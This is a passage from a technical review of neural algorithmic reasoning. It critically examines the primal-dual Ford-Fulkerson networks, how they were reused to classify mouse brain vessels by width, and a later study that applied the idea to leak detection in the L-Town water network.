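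This design is more general, but it doesn't replace the 2023 model. Hitting set is a minimisation problem, and He and Vitercik note that maximisation problems would need some reworking. Writing minimum cut as shown above would also require a node for every route from s to t, which is impractical in a large graph.

The network was trained on 1,000 graphs of 16 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes. At the largest size, its solutions were 4% better than the algorithm's for vertex cover and 9% better for set cover, a related problem, but 3% worse for hitting set. On a benchmark of hard vertex cover problems, its solutions were 2% to 3% above the optimum, compared with about 6% for the algorithm. Gurobi, a commercial solver, did slightly better than the network when given one second. Starting Gurobi from the network's solutions cut its average solving time on 600-node graphs from 231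 to 210 seconds, although the spread between runs was almost as large as this reduction.

None of their experiments removes only the dual. The closest comparisons, on vertex cover, are with two networks that learn only the primal variables but also don't use the bipartite layout. The table shows the objective value of each model's solutions divided by that of the algorithm's solutions, so lower is better.

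| Model | 16 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Full model, maximum pooling | 0.968 | 1.007 |
| Without optimal solutions | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Without the algorithm's steps | 1.142 | 1.095 |
| Primal only, standard network | 0.998 | 1.018 |
| Primal only, more expressive network | 0.982 | 1.005 |

Much of the full model's lead comes from the optimal solutions. Without them, it is at best marginally better than the primal-only networks at 16 nodes and beats them by 1% to 2% at 1,024. This hints that the primal-dual design helps with larger graphs. But the design also changes the layout and the pooling, and switching the full model to maximum pooling alone makes it 5% worse at 1,024 nodes. One could isolate the dual's effect by training the same bipartite network without giving it the correct values of δ_T.

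## Reusing the trained network to classify brain vessels

Numeroso and colleagues also tested their trained network on data that Ford-Fulkerson itself can't use: maps of the blood vessels in mouse brains.

### Sorting vessels by width

In *Whole Brain Vessel Graphs* (2021), Paetzold, McGinnis and colleagues turned microscope images of whole mouse brains into graphs. Each edge is a stretch of vessel, and most nodes are points where vessels branch or end. The experiments in *Dual Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) use three brains, called CD1-E-1, CD1-E-2 and CD1-E-3, whose graphs have 5.8, 2.2 and 3.1 million edges.

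The task is to put every edge into one of three classes. Numeroso and colleagues call them capillaries (95% of edges), veins (4%) and arteries (1%), but these names are misleading because the benchmark defines the classes by width. Paetzold and colleagues count a vessel as a capillary if its minimum radius is below 15 micrometres, as an arteriole or venule (a small artery or vein) from 15 to 40, and as an artery or vein above 40. The rarest class therefore contains both large arteries and large veins, and the task never requires distinguishing arteries from veins.

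The classifier receives each vessel's length, the straight-line distance between its ends, and its curvature, which is the length divided by that distance. A vessel 60 units long whose ends are 50 units apart has a curvature of 1.2. None of these features measures width. The dataset includes radii, which could be used to estimate capacities, but they can't serve as inputs because the labels are derived from them.

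A classifier that labelled every vessel a capillary would be right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, would be only 33%. In tests on a different brain, Paetzold and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 42% from an ordinary feed-forward network and 71% from GraphSAGE, a graph neural network that combines each vessel's features with those of its neighbours.

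### Training new encoders

Numeroso and colleagues moved their network to the vessel graphs in four steps:

1. They took a PGN-max network trained on 16-node graphs, removed its capacity encoder and added a linear encoder for each of the three vessel features.
2. They froze everything else and trained the new encoders to reproduce Ford-Fulkerson on an artificial vessel graph with 3,159 nodes and 3,234 edges. As s and t they picked two nodes as far apart as the graph allows.
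3. They ran one step of this network on each real graph. Adding the vectors of the two nodes at the ends of an edge gave a vector for that edge.
4. They trained ordinary classifiers on the real graphs, with the edge vectors as extra inputs to the final layer.

In the second step, the network has to make up for the missing capacities. Its targets are Ford-Fulkerson's flows, which depend on capacity, but its inputs describe only the shape of each vessel. To get the flows right, the encoders must pass on any information about capacity that length, distance and curvature contain. The dual version's error fell further than the primal version's in this step, and Numeroso takes this as a sign that the dual version can generalise the algorithm to the new data. However, the error curve appears to come from the same graph that the encoders trained on, so it is better evidence of fit than of generalisation.

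"Dual Algorithmic Reasoning" stresses that the networks are "only trained on graphs with 16 nodes" and still produce useful vectors for graphs with millions of nodes. This leaves out the encoders, which were trained on a much larger graph of vessels. The omission isn't huge, because the processors did learn from 16-node graphs alone and the encoders are small. In the dual version, each of the three encoders turns one number into 65, so together they have only a few hundred weights. But the processors would have no usable input without the encoders.

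### What the extra vectors add

The obvious baseline is Node2Vec, a general method for describing nodes by their position in a graph. It takes random walks along the edges (here ten from each node, each 40 steps long) and learns similar vectors for nodes that often appear close together on these walks. The table gives the balanced accuracy of C-SAGE, a version of GraphSAGE that saves memory by training on one cluster of the graph at a time. Scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

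| Vectors added to C-SAGE | CD1-E-3 | CD1-E-2 | CD1-E-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 81.8 | 59.3 |
| Node2Vec | 68.6 | 84.8 | 67.4 |
| Primal | 67.3 | 82.5 | 67.7 |
| Dual | 70.2 | 85.6 | 68.1 |
| Dual and Node2Vec | 70.4 | 88.3 | 67.0 |

The dual vectors improve C-SAGE on all three brains. According to the paper's abstract, learning flow and cut together is "critical" to this. That is a fair description for the two smaller graphs, where the dual version leads the primal version by about 3 points. On CD1-E-3, the primal vectors make C-SAGE slightly worse.

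On CD1-E-1, the largest graph, the primal vectors gain 8.4 points and the dual version gains 8.8. The two tie at 75.8% on the paper's other measure, the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well a classifier ranks vessels rather than how many it labels correctly.

The 8.8-point gain over plain C-SAGE is also less impressive than it looks, because plain C-SAGE does unusually badly on this graph. It scores 5.4 points below plain GraphSAGE here, although it comfortably beats GraphSAGE on the other two graphs. Numeroso and colleagues found that the benchmark's recommended settings worked poorly for C-SAGE on this graph and ran a small search for better ones. The best dual result beats plain GraphSAGE by 3.4 points.

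The test scores also leave out the pipeline version, so we can't tell from them whether learning the cut jointly helps more than just having it. This omission matters because a pipeline with the right cut did about as well as the dual version on the synthetic graphs. The paper doesn't specify whether the three runs used different pre-trained networks or only retrained the classifier. If they used only one primal and one dual network, some of the gap between the two could be due to chance.

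A linear classifier gives a cleaner comparison. It can't look at a vessel's neighbours itself, so it depends on what the vectors already contain.

| Input to linear classifier | CD1-E-3 | CD1-E-2 | CD1-E-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features only | 39.3 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| With Node2Vec | 43.9 | 71.9 | 46.1 |
| With primal | 48.6 | 58.7 | 45.3 |
| With dual | 53.8 | 67.3 | 48.1 |
| With dual and Node2Vec | 53.9 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

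Here the dual vectors beat the primal ones by 5.2, 8.6 and 2.8 points, which is the best evidence that learning the cut helps with vessels. However, Node2Vec beats the dual vectors by 4.6 points on CD1-E-2, although the paper describes the dual vectors as consistently better. (On that graph the dual vectors do win on the ROC measure, by 71.8% to 62.6%.)

Node2Vec works only from the connections between vessels. The network trained by Numeroso and colleagues also receives the shape of every vessel, and its encoders have learned from an artificial graph how shape relates to flow. Because it has this extra relevant information, the strong performance of its dual vectors is less remarkable than they suggest, even though Node2Vec trained on the real brain graphs and their network did not.

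Combining the Node2Vec and dual vectors gives better results than using the dual vectors alone in eight of nine comparisons across the linear classifier, GraphSAGE and C-SAGE. GraphSAGE with both achieves the highest score on any brain, 89.2% on CD1-E-2. "Dual Algorithmic Reasoning" attributes the improvement to Node2Vec describing structure and the dual vectors describing blood flow. The scores support the idea that the two contain different information, but not that the dual vectors describe blood flow.

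One likely advantage of the dual vectors, that a classifier trained on them could be used on another brain, remains untested. The benchmark divides the vessels of a single brain at random into training and test sets, so a test vessel usually has training vessels close by. This suits Node2Vec, whose vectors largely encode location. But Node2Vec has to learn a new, unrelated set of vectors for each brain, so a classifier trained on one brain's vectors would be of little use on another. The dual network applies the same calculation to every brain, so a classifier trained on its vectors for CD1-E-1 could at least be tried on CD1-E-2.

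### Does the network simulate blood flow?

Numeroso and colleagues argue that simulating blood flow through the whole brain should help with the task, and credit the dual vectors' success to a simulation of flow. It is hard to see how one step could simulate this flow. After one round, even the exact algorithm has sent flow along only a single path, which on CD1-E-1 would leave nearly all of the 5.8 million edges at zero.

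The network's single step probably reaches even less of the graph. In the paper's equations, a step passes once through the path-finding processor and once through the flow processor. A PGN sends messages only between neighbours, so a node's vector would depend on nodes at most two edges away. A diagram in Numeroso's dissertation shows the path-finding processor running repeatedly, which would extend this range. But information would still move only one edge per round, and if the 3.6 million nodes of CD1-E-1 formed a cube, it would be about 150 nodes across. GraphSAGE, with four layers, already draws on vessels four edges away. If the step is as local as the equations imply, the extra vectors don't help by giving the classifier information about more distant vessels.

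In his essay in The Gradient, Veličković points out that the vessel graph is 180,000 times larger than the graphs used for learning the algorithm. By number of nodes, the three graphs are about 104,000 to 228,000 times larger than a 16-node graph, and 530 to 1,150 times larger than the artificial vessel graph. But a calculation that looks only at a small neighbourhood is no harder on a large graph, because the network just repeats it more often. A real test of scale would be running Ford-Fulkerson to the end on such a graph, which nobody attempted here.

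Maximum flow is also a poor model of blood flow. It is the most that a network could carry from one source to one sink, whereas blood enters and leaves the brain at several points and divides according to pressure and resistance. By Poiseuille's law, smooth flow through a narrow tube is proportional to the pressure difference times the fourth power of the radius, divided by the length. If two equally long vessels join the same two points and one is twice as wide, the wide one carries 16 times as much blood. Ford-Fulkerson may instead fill the narrow vessel and leave the wide one nearly empty if a bottleneck elsewhere limits the total flow. The maximum flow problem also doesn't include vessel length.

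The vectors can still be useful, because the task is to classify vessels by width, not flow. A simpler explanation for the gains is that the encoders learned from the artificial graph how a vessel's shape relates to its capacity, and the processors combined this information across neighbouring vessels into a rough estimate of width. That estimate would help a classifier even if the network didn't simulate any flow.

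Two experiments could check this, but the paper reports neither. One would train a small network to predict radius directly on the same artificial graph and give its vectors to the classifiers. The other would replace the frozen processors with untrained ones. The primal version is a partial control, since its encoders had the same training. The dual version outperforms it, which suggests that learning the cut changed the processors in some useful way, though they could still have learned something other than flow.

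### How useful is the result?

In the same essay, Veličković presents the experiment as one of several successes for neural algorithmic reasoning and writes that it surpassed the previous best graph neural networks. The comparison is narrower than that sounds. Paetzold and colleagues had published classification scores for only one brain, and it isn't among the three used in 2023. The scores to beat therefore came from Numeroso and colleagues' own runs of the benchmark's models. (Veličković may also have covered the work in *The Melting Pot of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, a talk at the Montreal research centre GERAD in August 2023, but the abstract promises only a selection of papers he had co-authored that year.)

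Numeroso makes a stronger claim in his dissertation, that the experiment is the first to prove that such networks are useful in the real world. The experiment does use real data, but nobody needs to predict the width class of these vessels, because the dataset already contains their radii. In *GEMINI* (2026), for example, researchers studying network entanglement sorted the vessels of CD1-E-1 directly by radius. A classifier would be useful on images too poor to measure width reliably. This could matter in stroke care, since Paetzold and colleagues note that doctors choose treatments partly by the size of the affected vessel, but the experiment doesn't test such a case.

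### Finding leaks in a water network

Veličković was confident that the vessel result would be "only the first of many". Zhang and Fink (2024), in *Algorithm-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Leakage Detection and Localization*, applied the idea to water pipes, where the practical need is clearer. They tested it on L-Town, a water network from a leak-detection competition. L-Town has 785 junctions and 905 pipes but only 33 pressure sensors.

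They trained a PGN to imitate Ford-Fulkerson on 1,000 random graphs of 16 nodes, with flow as the only final output and no minimum cut. Then they froze the processor and trained new encoders and decoders on simulated leak-free pressures from L-Town. One copy of the model estimates the pressure at every junction from current sensor readings. A second copy uses earlier readings to predict what the pressures should be if nothing is leaking. If the gap between the two estimates differs sharply between the two ends of a pipe for six hours, the system reports a leak.

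The baseline, ChebNet, is a graph neural network with no algorithmic training. Zhang and Fink also built two hybrids that feed the vectors from the Ford-Fulkerson model into ChebNet, one at the start and the other just before the last layer. The pressure errors below are for estimating current pressures.

| Model | Pressure error | Error after moving sensors | Leaks found, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
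| ChebNet | 0.46% | 17.1% | 15 |
| Ford-Fulkerson model | 0.41% | 9.3% | 22 |
| Hybrid, vectors at the start | 0.36% | 2.3% | 17 |
| Hybrid, vectors before last layer | 0.24% | 11.1% | 19 |

With the sensors in their usual places, the Ford-Fulkerson model's advantage over ChebNet is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.1 points. This advantage is much clearer when the sensors move to random junctions that the models didn't train on, which tests the kind of generalisation that neural algorithmic reasoning is supposed to provide. ChebNet's error rises to 17.1%, while the first hybrid's rises to only 2.3%.

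The leak counts are harder to interpret. Zhang and Fink lowered each model's alarm threshold until it caught at least 12 of the 14 leaks in the previous year's data. The Ford-Fulkerson model needed a very low threshold, so it found 22 leaks but also raised many false alarms. They don't report how many false alarms any model raised, so we can't tell whether finding 19 leaks is a better result than finding 15.

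Like the vessel experiment, the study includes no model with an untrained processor or one trained on an unrelated algorithm, so the improvement could come from the extra network rather than from learning Ford-Fulkerson. The hybrids are also larger than ChebNet alone. The processor never learned the minimum cut, so the results don't show whether duality helps. Adding a cut output to the pre-training and repeating the moved-sensor test would be a simple way to find out.
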